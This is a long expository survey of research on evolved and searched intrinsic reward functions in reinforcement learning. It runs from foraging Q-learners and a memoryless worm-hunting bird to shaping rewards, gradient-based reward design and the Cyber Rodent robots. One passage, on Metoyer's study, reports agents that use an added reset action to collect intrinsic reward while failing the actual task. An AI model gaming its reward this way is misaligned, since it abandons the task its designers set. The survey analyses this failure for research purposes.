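Nearly all the rewards for being hungry are negative, including those in the fitness-based functions. This is due more to how Q-learning begins than to hunger.

All estimates start within 0.001 of zero. Suppose every step without food gives −0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1. Trying an action once lowers its estimate to about −0.005, below that of every untried action, so the agent keeps trying new actions until it finds food. The starting values are called optimistic because zero is better than what the agent usually gets. If steps without food give 0 instead, as in a simple fitness-based function, the estimates barely change before the first meal. Until then, the agent follows the tiny random differences between its starting estimates and explores only through occasional random actions.

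The berry forager shows the effect on a small scale. It was slow to leave the den because walking gave a reward of −0.1 and staying gave 0. If staying also gave −0.1, the forager would stay for at most two steps after its first meal before walking again, even without random exploration.

Optimism affects how an agent learns without changing what it should do. In the constant boxes condition, the best fitness-based function gives 0.7 for being fed and −0.005 otherwise. Adding 0.005 to both numbers turns it into a simple fitness-based function with exactly the same optimal policy. The only thing lost is the optimism. (This holds only because these agents cannot die.)

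Singh and colleagues report that the best reward function for the boxes beat the best simple fitness-based one by a large margin, and they presume that optimism is the reason. They therefore include the second class of functions, which reward only food but can use a negative number for everything else. The best functions in both experiments beat this class too, so optimism cannot fully explain their advantage.

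Dabney and Barto later ran the boxes task with the reward function that Singh and colleagues had found and with a simple handmade reward for food. The first earned a total fitness of 13,374 and the second 11,847. These totals seem to cover 30 lives, which would mean about 446 and 395 meals per life. In their other two tasks, Dabney and Barto's simple reward included a small negative reward for every step without success. If it did here too, rewarding the agent for what it does with the boxes added about 13% to what optimism alone achieved. The gain is real but much smaller than the comparison with a simple fitness-based reward would suggest.

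That estimate is uncertain, partly because Dabney and Barto used a somewhat different learner. In their version of the hungry-thirsty task, they do not report a clear advantage for the winning function over a plain reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 for everything else. A cleaner test would give each reward function its own best starting estimates, as Singh and colleagues did with the learning rate and exploration rate, so that the reward values would not also have to compensate for the starting estimates.

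### Reward functions written as programs

Trying every combination works only when there are few numbers to choose. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming instead. This method keeps a population of small computer programs, scores each one, and makes new programs by altering and recombining the most successful. Here, each program computes a reward from facts about the agent's situation. Its score is the fitness of agents that learn from that reward, across many placements of food and water.

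Niekum used PushGP, a system that can in principle express any computable function. Programs that received only hunger and thirst did better than the winner of the 2009 search. They had the same information as that winner, but they could use any number, not just those on Singh and colleagues' grid.

Niekum then also gave the programs the agent's two coordinates. This made the search harder, and for about ten generations these programs lagged behind those without coordinates, but in the end they did slightly better. Food and water were always in corners, but could be in any of them, so a program could have used the coordinates to reward visits to corners in general rather than to a particular one. Niekum does not explain what the programs did with the coordinates.

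Other runs added two or four inputs that were random numbers. These slowed evolution relatively little, so selection seems able to pick out the relevant inputs without an experimenter choosing them beforehand. This partly addresses the worry about hand-picked features in the boxes experiment. Still, four useful inputs and four useless ones are few compared with everything an animal can sense.

In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) suggest that searching for a reward function might be especially useful when environments differ between lives, when they change during a life, and when lives are short. Their evolved programs add to the usual task reward instead of replacing it. W. Langdon, who compiled a bibliography of genetic programming, describes the improvement as statistically significant but apparently slight in the unchanging world, and larger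 when the world changed or the agents were short-lived. We would expect this if evolved rewards mainly save learning time, because an agent with plenty of time in a stable world can learn for itself that it needs water.

Dabney and Barto tried a faster search, which took minutes rather than hours. After each life, they worked backwards through every learning update to calculate how a small change in each reward would have affected the total fitness, then adjusted the rewards in the direction that helped. For the boxes, the resulting function achieved a total fitness of 13,833, about 3% more than the function from the exhaustive search. But agents with the new function learned very quickly in some placements and failed to learn in others, a trade-off that is worthwhile if only total fitness counts.

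The method also has trouble getting started, because the life of an agent that never eats contains no information about which way to change the rewards. This happened often enough in the hungry-thirsty task that Dabney and Barto had to add random changes. Evolution has a similar difficulty when no member of a population succeeds at all, although a population gives it many chances.

### Rewards that fit only one learner

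A good reward function can reduce how far ahead an agent needs to plan. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) looked for reward functions with which even a short-sighted agent would choose the right actions. On a standard small grid, a random search found functions that still worked at a discount factor of around 0.55. Linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints, lowered the discount factor to almost zero. An agent with a discount factor of zero considers only its next reward, so the right action in every state has to give the highest immediate reward. Unlike evolution, this method requires someone to know the right actions in advance.

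If rewards can make up for short-sightedness, the best reward function should depend on how short-sighted the agent is. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this with the hungry-thirsty task. They shortened each attempt to 200 steps, but gave each Q-learner 2,000 attempts with food and water in the same places. They excluded reward functions that were obviously wrong and ranked the remaining 5,196 by how much the agents ate. Then they changed one setting of the learner and ranked the functions again.

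They also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. This took much more computing time, so they used only 107 reward functions. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Learners compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
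| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

How well a reward function works for one learner thus barely predicts how well it works for another. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely and fails on new data. One function, for example, gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. In 1,000 further runs, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 were fed for an average of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average was only about 5,000 to 20,000.

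The low correlations may exaggerate the overfitting. Each ranking used an average of ten runs per reward function, and some placements of food and water are much harder than others. Dabney and Barto found these differences so large that they compared reward functions only on identical sets of placements. Without such matching, two rankings could disagree considerably even if the learner were the same. It would help to know how closely repeated rankings for the same learner agree. But the further runs leave little doubt that overfitting occurs. Booth and colleagues also tested the best function for one learner against the top three for another, and the difference was statistically significant in 16 of 18 comparisons.

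Booth and colleagues' best functions also cast some doubt on whether the reward needs to depend on thirst. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best function was a fitness-based one that gave 0.5 for being fed and −0.05 for being hungry, whether or not the agent was thirsty. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was even simpler, with 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues had found that every function that beat the fitness-based ones penalized thirst. One likely reason for the difference is that Booth and colleagues' Q-learners had more than five times as many steps to learn in.

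Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to solve the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward for being fed, yet 97% of the participants added something to it. Under 53% of the final reward functions, even a perfect learner would have eaten less than it could in at least one placement. For instance, one participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. If food and water are in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward function is to stay at the water.

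Most participants had ranked the four states from best to worst and chosen reward values to match. They did not consider how rewards add up when an agent can stay in a fairly good state indefinitely. A selection process that scores whole lives is less prone to this mistake, because an agent that stays at the water has no fitness.

A reward function can overfit to the learning algorithm used to test it. Among the 22 participants who had tried several functions and ended with one that worked at least in the easy placements, 15 had abandoned a function that did much better with one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, one participant's discarded function produced 138,092 fed steps in total, while the final choice produced 1,031. Evolution also tests a reward function only on the learners that happen to carry it.

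This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' definition, in which a reward function is optimal for a particular agent A, but it limits what we can conclude from the winning numbers. A thirst penalty of 0.04 suits a Q-learner that starts near zero and lives for 75,000 steps in this world. If evolution gave that learner a longer life or a better memory, the same penalty might no longer help. Booth and colleagues advise engineers to define reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learner. Singh and colleagues' framework already does this by separating the fitness function from the reward function. To find out whether a liking for water reflects the world or the learner, we would have to repeat the search with several different learners and see whether it evolves each time.

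## A forager that cannot see its food: rewards that make up for an agent's limits

If the best reward function depends on the learner, a reward function might make up for a weakness in the learner. Singh and colleagues showed this in the second experiment of their 2010 paper, with a simulated bird that looks for worms. The bird can plan as far ahead as it needs to, but it cannot remember where it has looked.

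### The worm experiment

The world is a 3 by 3 grid. Walls separate the rows into three corridors that connect only at the left end. One worm lies at the right end of one corridor. The bird can move in four directions or eat. When it eats the worm, it is fed for one step, and a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two corridors. A life lasts 10,000 steps, and fitness is the number of worms eaten.

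The bird observes its position, whether it is hungry, and whether it is on the same square as a worm. After finding the top corridor empty, it ought to try the other two, but its next observation does not include where it has just been.

The Q-learners in the earlier experiments adjusted their estimates a little at a time. This bird instead builds a model of the world by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. At every step, it computes the policy that would bring the most reward if the model were correct and takes that policy's first action, breaking ties at random. The model is wrong because it treats the bird's observation as the full state of the world. It gives each corridor end a fixed chance of having a worm, no matter how recently the bird looked there.

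Singh and colleagues searched over reward functions with two weights:

r = β_F × (1 if fed, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The term 1 − 1/c is 0 if that was one step ago, 0.5 if two steps ago and 0.95 if 20 steps ago. A positive β_c therefore rewards the bird for taking actions it hasn't taken recently in its current state. With β_F = 1 and β_c = 0, the function is the fitness-based reward. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the bird's behaviour, so the search only had to cover pairs of weights whose squares add up to 1.

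Sorg and colleagues ran the same birds for 200,000 steps and added a bird that learns to track where the worm could be. The table shows both sets of results.

| Bird | β_F | β_c | Worms in 10,000 steps | Steps per worm over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | 1 | 0 | 1.09 | about 116,000 |
| Random actions | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | about 167 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 | 13.4 |
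| Keeps track of the worm | – | – | – | 8.7 |

The last bird does about as well as possible. Given the distances between the corridor ends, a bird with perfect memory would need 8.67 steps per worm on average.

The bird with the best reward function got about 376 times as many worms as the one with the fitness-based reward, but this comparison overstates its advantage. The fitness-based bird never acts at random once it has a plan, and a few random moves would have helped it a great deal. The bird that always acts at random is a fairer baseline, and the bird with the best reward function still got almost seven times as many worms.

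The two papers' results for the best bird don't quite match. At 13.4 steps per worm, it should eat about 745 worms in 10,000 steps, but the reported total is 409. Either the bird is much slower early in life, or the experiments differed in some way that neither paper mentions.

### Why one bird gets stuck and another keeps searching

Suppose the first worm is in the top corridor. The life of a bird with the fitness-based reward then goes like this:

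1. The bird wanders at random, because every action has an estimated value of zero until its first meal.
2. It enters the end of the top corridor, finds the worm and eats it. The next worm appears in the middle or bottom corridor.
3. So far, the bird has found a worm every time it entered the top end, so its model puts the chance of finding one there at 100%. It steps back and enters again.
4. There is no worm. If the bird had entered only once before, the estimate falls to 1/2, and further failures reduce it to 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

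After 1,000 failures, the estimate is about 0.1%, which is still higher than the estimate of zero for the other two corridors, where the bird has never found a worm. So the bird goes back to the top end again. No worm will appear there until the bird eats somewhere else, which it has no reason to try. Singh and colleagues describe the model as hallucinating food in places where the bird has eaten before. An average of 1.09 worms means that nearly every bird ate one worm and then no more.

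Now suppose a bird with the best reward function is in the same position. It has just come back from the empty top end and is standing in the middle of the top corridor. It last went east from this square two steps ago and last went west from it 20 steps ago. The two moves give these rewards:

- east: 0.989 × (1 − 1/2) ≈ 0.49
- west: 0.989 × (1 − 1/20) ≈ 0.94

If the bird kept going back and forth to the top end, it would repeat each move every second step and get a reward of about 0.49 each time. If it leaves, it can get roughly 0.94 for each move in the left-hand column and the next corridor that it has neglected for about as long. Being fed for one step adds only 0.147, so even if the model assigned a worm a probability of 1, eating it would not make up for the difference over several moves. The bird leaves, and the corridor it just searched gradually becomes attractive again. This keeps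 the bird moving from corridor to corridor for its whole life.

The weight on being fed is small, but the bird needs it. Singh and colleagues note that without it, the bird would eat a worm it was standing on only when it happened to explore that action.

The term 1 − 1/c effectively gives the bird a memory, because its rewards depend on where it has been and its observation does not. The memory is crude, because the bird also gets a reward for walking into a wall or trying to eat where there is no worm, if it hasn't done so lately. These actions probably account for much of its inefficiency. It needs 13.4 steps per worm, while a bird that visited the corridor ends in a fixed order would need only 9.

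Singh and colleagues use this result to explain why curiosity and a liking for novelty depend so much on an animal's internal state. The worm's location keeps changing, but every bird in every life has the same kind of record of its own past actions, so selection can make use of that record. The experiment supports only part of this explanation. The researchers supplied the record because they expected it to help, and the search only had to find the right balance between two weights. The experiment did not test whether evolution would produce such a record.

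### Which limits a reward function can offset

Sorg and colleagues claim that rewarding something other than fitness can bring a limited agent closer to what an unlimited agent would achieve. The agent may plan only a few steps ahead, lack information about the state of the world, or use a model or learning method that cannot represent the world properly. The agents in Singh and colleagues' boxes experiment were also limited by their short lives, since most died before they could learn the best policy.

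The advantage should disappear for an agent with no such limits. It should also disappear in the long run for an ordinary learner in a stable world, if the learner observes everything it needs and its learning method is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. But a different reward function may still help that learner in its early steps, which also count toward its fitness.

Sorg and colleagues tested this by letting the bird see the worm at all times and limiting how far ahead it could plan. From the farthest point, the bird needs six moves to reach the worm, one step to eat it and one more for its plan to include being fed, so a planning depth of 8 is enough. They searched separately for the best pair of weights at each depth from 0 to 9.

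At depth 0, the bird doesn't plan, so it acts at random whatever its reward function. At depths 8 and 9, the fitness-based reward already leads to the best behaviour. The best reward function helped at the depths in between, where a bird with the fitness-based reward has nothing to guide it if the worm is too far away to reach within its plan. In some cases, a bird with the best reward function did as well as a bird with the fitness-based reward that planned two steps further ahead.

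Two more tests used worlds that the agent's model could not represent correctly. In the first, the middle of the grid is a dark room with two squares that look the same to the bird. A bird rewarded only for food keeps walking in and out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. In the second, a fan blows the bird away from the worm. The bird's model leaves out the link between the wind and the worm's location, so the bird keeps trying to push past the fan when going around would be quicker.

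Here the reward functions had three terms: one for food, one for places where the model's predictions had recently been wrong, and a temporary one for actions the bird had rarely tried. The best weights for the dark room were 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047, so the reward function strongly penalized the bird for being in places where its model had recently failed. The table gives the number of worms per 1,000 steps.

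| Reward function | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Food only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best route around the obstacle | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Each reward function worked almost as well in the other world as in its own. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 also made little difference. This is more encouraging than Booth and colleagues' results, in which the best reward function for one learner was often poor for another. The reason may be that only the world changed here, not the learner. A dislike of places where the model fails helps this bird in any world where it can avoid them.

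The last test used a standard problem that the researchers had not designed, a two-jointed robot arm that has to swing its tip above a line. A Q-learner rewarded for the height of the tip finished 50 attempts in fewer steps than one that only lost a point at every step. The height reward helped at every level of detail in the learner's value function except the coarsest, which could not represent the information about height well enough for the learner to use it.

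### Paying for the search

These comparisons leave out the computation needed to find the reward function. Running thousands of simulated lives takes far more of it than letting one bird plan a few steps further. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) therefore distinguished weak from strong mitigation. Weak mitigation means that some reward function makes a limited agent do better than the original objective does. Strong mitigation means that the agent still does better when the search for that function counts toward the same limit on computation.

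They tested strong mitigation with an agent made of an actor and a critic. The actor plans its actions using its current reward function. The critic observes how well the agent is doing on the real objective and keeps changing the actor's reward function. A conventional agent with the same budget has no critic and uses all of it for planning.

In a slightly larger version of the visible-worm world, the agent with a critic did better when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, deeper planning worked better, and at depth 11 the conventional agent behaved optimally. The researchers also found crossover points in three other tasks when they gave the actor a model, at about 8 milliseconds in a larger foraging world, 2 milliseconds in one with dark rooms and 4 milliseconds in a task where a taxi collects and delivers passengers.

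In the taxi task, a critic that looked for a single reward function to use everywhere did badly, because the taxi needs different subgoals before and after it picks up a passenger. A critic that chose a reward function for each situation did well, except when the actor also had to learn its model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it failed then because the actor kept changing.

The largest test was the board game Othello. At the most demanding setting, the critic nearly doubled the time per move, but the agent with a critic still played better than the agent without one when both had the same time. Each agent played 30,000 games per trial against one fixed opponent, so the rewards it learned may partly suit that opponent.

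Strong mitigation matters to an engineer with limited resources, but weak mitigation is enough for an evolved forager, because earlier generations have already searched for a good reward function. A newborn inherits that function and can use all its own time and energy to find food.

### Why shaping rewards cannot help the bird

Engineers have a safer way to add rewards, called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

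γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a life without end, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the potential of the first state, which is the same for every policy. The extra rewards therefore change all policies' returns by the same amount.

For example, we could give the berry patch a potential of 0.5 and the den a potential of 0. With γ at 0.9, walking to the patch adds 0.45 to the reward, so the forager's first walk brings 0.35 instead of −0.1 and it learns to leave the den at once. Eating returns it to the den and subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Discounted to the start of the trip, the two changes add up to 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5, which is zero. The forager learns faster, but it cannot gain extra reward by going back and forth.

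The only reward Ackley and Littman's agents received had almost this form. If a learner added up all its future rewards without discounting, the total would depend only on its first and last situations, but their agents learned from each change separately.

Singh and colleagues give two reasons why shaping cannot replace the rewards they found. One is that the effect of shaping wears off, as the effect of high starting estimates did in the boxes experiment. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping a Q-learner is equivalent to starting it with different estimates.

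The other reason applies directly to the bird in the worm experiment. Shaping helps agents that are slow to find the best policy for their reward function, such as the robots for which Elfwing and colleagues evolved shaping rewards. The bird has no such delay because it computes the best policy for its model at every step. The cancellation above works for any transition probabilities, including the wrong ones in the bird's model, so shaping would change the estimated value of all actions in a given state by the same amount. The bird would choose the same action and go back to the empty corridor. To get the bird out, a reward function has to change which policy is best.

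Without the guarantee, a reward function that can improve the best policy can also make it worse. Singh and colleagues rely on the outer loop to reject harmful reward functions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts methods by whether they preserve the best policy. It likewise lists a method that tunes its extra rewards for performance on the real task, without a theorem showing that they preserve the best policy.

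### Following the gradient

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, another paper from 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis replaced exhaustive search with policy gradient for reward design, a method that improves the reward function during a single life.

The method treats the reward weights as settings of the policy, because planning turns a reward function into behaviour. At each step, the agent does the following:

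1. It plans with its current reward function and gives each action a score.
2. It chooses an action at random, with much higher probabilities for actions with higher scores.
3. It calculates how a small change in each reward weight would have changed the probability of the chosen action. It keeps a running total of these effects in which recent actions count most.
4. If it achieves the real objective, such as eating a worm, it changes the weights in the direction that would have made its recent actions more likely.

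Sorg and colleagues proved that the weights converge under certain conditions, usually to a local optimum. They then tried the method in the worm world, starting in most tests from the fitness-based reward. When the agent could see the worm but planned fewer than six steps ahead, adapting the reward function made it eat more. Adapting made no difference at a planning depth of six, which was enough to reach any worm in this version. When the agent could not see the worm, adapting helped at every depth, though only slightly if the agent did not plan at all. Agents that kept the fitness-based reward did worse if they planned than if they did not, as in the original experiment.

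In another test, the agent's model left out the walls between the corridors. Sorg and colleagues allowed a separate reward for every combination of observation and action, and agents of every planning depth eventually reached the best possible performance. They took more than ten times as long as agents with a correct model, and among them, those that planned furthest ahead learned most slowly.

This success follows from a simple construction. Let C(o, a) be any table of scores for actions, and let T be the agent's model, however bad. If the reward is

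R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max C(o′, ·)

where the sum runs over all possible next observations o′, then planning with T gives exactly the scores in C. A reward function with this much freedom can produce any policy based on current observations, so it is really a policy in another form. Looking at its rewards would tell us little about what is good for the agent, since many of them would only be there to cancel errors in the model.

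The method also needs a signal each time the agent achieves the real objective. This is easy to provide if the objective is eating worms, but evolution provides no such signal for an animal's eventual number of descendants. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, extended the approach to teams, in which each member learns its own reward function to improve the team's result.

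### Rewards for a whole lifetime

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) returned to the original two loops, in which only the reward function passes from one lifetime to the next. Each lifetime consists of hundreds of episodes, or separate attempts at a task. The agent starts each lifetime with a random policy and learns only from its intrinsic reward. Its fitness is the total extrinsic reward, the reward defined by the task itself, that it collects over the lifetime.

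The intrinsic reward comes from a recurrent neural network, a kind of network with memory. It receives the agent's whole history, including the extrinsic rewards of earlier episodes. The gradient for its parameters η has three factors:

lifetime return × effect of the policy parameters θ on the chosen action × effect of η on θ

The last factor measures how a change in the reward would have changed what the agent learned, which makes this a search over reward functions. Calculating it through thousands of learning updates would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues follow the effect through a limited number of updates and use a second network to estimate the return from the rest of the lifetime.

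They designed four small grid worlds to find out what such a reward function could learn.

In Empty Rooms, an invisible goal stays in one place for the agent's lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward function encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and from then on to go straight back to it. Two standard curiosity rewards, one based on how rarely the agent had visited a place and the other on prediction errors, kept the agent exploring even after it had found the goal.

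Random ABC has three objects whose rewards change from one lifetime to the next. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward function discouraged the agent from visiting B, encouraged it to try A and C in different episodes, and then favoured whichever had turned out better.

Key-Box turns the three objects into boxes and adds a key that the agent must collect before it can open any of them. The key itself is worth nothing. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward function explored almost optimally. As with water in the hungry-thirsty experiment, selection favoured a reward for something useful only as a step towards something else.

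In the fourth world, objects A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward function began giving negative rewards for the behaviour that was still best. This weakened the agent's habit, so it adapted faster after the swap. No single agent could have learned to prepare for its first swap from its own experience, but the swaps came at the same times in every lifetime, so a reward function learned across many lifetimes could anticipate them.

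Zheng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without access to the agent's history, the reward function did much worse. Training it to maximise the return of each episode instead of the whole lifetime hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms. Visiting object A may reduce the return of the current episode, so an objective that covers only that episode will discourage the visit even if the information would increase returns over the next hundred.

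As with the bird in its corridors, the reward made up for a limit in the agents. They could carry information about the objects from one episode to the next only through slow changes in their policies, but the reward network could retain that information and steer them accordingly. A learner with its own memory has less need for this. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with RL², which trains a policy with a memory across many lifetimes and passes on the policy itself. RL² did better overall because its agents could already move around at the start of each lifetime, although agents with the learned reward eventually reached a similar level.

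The order reversed when Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down. Agents with the inherited policies then did poorly in Random ABC, while new agents could still learn from the inherited reward function. The reward function also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves. It depended on what happened in the world, regardless of which action caused it. The researchers say that rewards capture "what" an agent should strive for and policies capture "how" it should behave.

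The reward function also helped Q-learners, although Zheng and colleagues had trained it on a different kind of learner. This is compatible with Booth and colleagues' results, because a reward function can help many learners without being the best one for most of them.

### A shortcut that the search never included

Later work has built on parts of this approach. Some researchers search for the whole learning rule instead of only the reward. Others still measure return across many attempts but set the reward by hand. *MAGE* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, rewards each attempt at a task for its improvement over the previous one. Without discounting, these improvements add up to the score of the last attempt, whereas Zheng and colleagues' lifetime return counts every attempt. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) borrows the distinction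 between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, treating the reward for correct answers as extrinsic and the reward for correct formatting as intrinsic.

The closest recent successor, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), tested a reward function found by search against a temptation that was absent from the search. The agents live in small rooms with keys, doors and boxes. They have four artificial needs, which they relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing something. An agent's drive is the sum of w × h² over the four needs, where h is the level of each need and w is its weight. The agent receives an intrinsic reward whenever its drive falls, in addition to the reward for completing the task.

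Metoyer searched for twelve numbers, which set the weight of each need, how much its event relieves it and how fast it grows back. One search chose new candidates based on earlier results, and another drew them at random. Together, the searches used 1,560 training runs on two tasks. Metoyer then tested the best candidates on a third task that neither search had used. The measure is the average success rate over all of training.

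| Reward | Door task (in search) | Box task (in search) | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task reward and novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best from adaptive search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Handmade needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The searched rewards clearly helped, even on the new task. The handmade reward did even better there, but Metoyer had specified in it which key and which door mattered for that task. The adaptive search had no clear advantage over random search on the tasks used for selection. Metoyer suggests that only a few choices were important, such as giving positive weights to picking things up and opening doors, and that about one random candidate in 16 would get them all right.

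Metoyer then retrained agents on the door task with the best reward from the adaptive search and gave them one extra action, which set all four needs to zero without penalty. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. The agents with the extra action also did worse than those trained with the task reward alone, although these results came from separate sets of runs.

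The agents with the extra action received slightly more intrinsic reward per episode, 0.637 compared with 0.592, out of a possible 0.64. A reset at the start of an episode gives the full 0.64. Three of the four needs never grow back during an episode, so picking up the key or opening the door after a reset gives no further intrinsic reward. In the search environments, relieving these needs had always required doing something that might help with the task. Rewarding relief itself had never lowered a candidate's fitness, so the search did not favor reward functions that would withstand the shortcut.

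## Robots that must find batteries: evolving rewards that speed learning

A robot that learns by trial and error can benefit from shaping rewards, unlike the bird in the worm experiment. If it gets a reward only for capturing a battery, it has to run into one by accident before it can learn anything about finding them. Elfwing and colleagues evolved shaping rewards for such robots, which needed batteries to survive and had to meet other robots to reproduce.

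The robots are called Cyber Rodents. Each is 22 cm long, weighs 1.75 kg and has two wheels, a camera and a magnetic jaw that latches onto battery packs. It can send its "genes" to another robot through an infrared port at the front. According to Elfwing's doctoral thesis, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), the project aims to understand where our reward and emotional systems come from by building agents that must preserve and reproduce themselves as animals do.

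### Selection without a ranking

The method, embodied evolution, comes from Watson, Ficici and Pollack, who used it in 2002 to evolve eight small robots that drove towards a light. The robots broadcast their genes to any others within range. More successful robots broadcast more often and were less likely to accept genes from others, so no central computer had to rank them. The floor supplied their electricity, and they did not have to seek each other out. Other early studies listed in the review *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* also gave robots a set task, such as avoiding obstacles or assembling themselves into a group. Elfwing wanted the robots' whole task to be finding energy and a mate.

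The project had only four Cyber Rodents, too few for a population. Each robot therefore hosts a group of virtual agents that take turns driving it. Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, give detailed settings for a later simulation with the same framework. Four robots share an arena of 2.5 by 2.5 metres with 4 to 16 batteries, and each hosts 20 agents. An agent drives for three periods of 400 steps, which adds up to a life of 288 seconds. One generation goes like this:

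1. An agent loses a little energy at every step and gains some whenever it captures a battery. If its energy runs out, it dies.
2. Two agents mate when their robots face each other at close range and exchange genes.
3. Each of the two then has a chance of reproducing that rises linearly with its energy. If it succeeds, two offspring join the pool in its own robot. In most cases one is a copy of each parent, apart from small mutations.
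4. Once all 20 agents in a robot have finished their lives or died early, the robot draws the next 20 at random from its pool.

Agents that mate often and have plenty of energy put more offspring into the pools, so their genes spread even though the final draw is random. An agent that dies early keeps the offspring it already has and loses only the matings it would have had later.

In an earlier version of the framework, fitness was the number of batteries an agent captured, and agents passed on estimates of their fitness when they mated. Elfwing compared this embodied evolution with ordinary centralized selection on the same score. The centrally selected agents captured more batteries, but the agents from embodied evolution mated more, because mating was the only way for their genes to spread.

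### What the robots inherited

In the 2014 version, an agent has 51 genes, each a number. The table shows what the genes control, what the agent learns, and what the designers decided.

| Part of the agent | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reward | Gives 1 for each battery captured, 1 for each successful mating and 0 otherwise | Designers |
| Shaping rewards | Add reward for progress towards a battery or another robot | 42 genes |
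| Learning parameters | Control the learning algorithm, including how much it explores | 4 genes |
| Behaviour selection | Switches between foraging and mating | 5 genes |
| Steering | Chooses movements within each behaviour | Learned from scratch in each life |

The designers also chose to use separate learners for foraging and mating, and they chose what each could sense. The foraging learner uses the distance and angle to the nearest battery. The mating learner uses the distance and angle to another robot's face or, if it can't see a face, to the lamp on another robot's tail.

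The shaping rewards are potential-based, so they leave the best policy unchanged. With the right inherited potential, driving towards a battery adds to an agent's reward and driving away subtracts from it, so the agent can learn which way to drive before it has captured one. Unlike Ackley and Littman's agents, the Cyber Rodents also get a separate reward, set by the designers, for capturing a battery.

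Without this basic reward, the agent's gains and losses from shaping would almost cancel over its life, so it would have no lasting reason to capture anything. Wiewiora proved that this kind of shaping amounts to a set of starting estimates, so the robots in effect inherited a rough value function for rewards that the designers chose.

Doya and Taniguchi (2019), in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, describe the aim more ambitiously, as testing whether a robot colony could acquire its own reward functions for the sake of survival and reproduction. They report that 40 generations of simulated evolution produced distinct reward functions for seeing a battery and seeing another robot. In Elfwing's framework, however, these functions only guide the agent towards goals that already had a fixed reward.

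The basic reward for mating is itself a proxy, because an agent gets it for every successful exchange of genes, whether or not any offspring result. In a study by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), simulated agents that learned from rewards based on energy alone lost their tendency to mate, so learning worked against evolution. Always giving a positive reward for mating solved the problem. Learning then kept alive populations that would have died out with evolution alone, though it also shielded poorly adapted agents from selection. A designer who wants both learning and reproduction may therefore have to reward reproduction explicitly or let a reward for it evolve.

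### How much the evolved rewards helped

The clearest speed-up comes from the mountain-car task, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Without guidance, a learner can take very long to reach the top for the first time. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolved shaping rewards together with learning parameters. According to Elfwing's thesis, in the best result initial performance improved by a factor of more than 10, and the learner reached a reliable policy more than 60 times faster. Both figures measure the combined effect, so we cannot tell how much of it was due to the shaping rewards.

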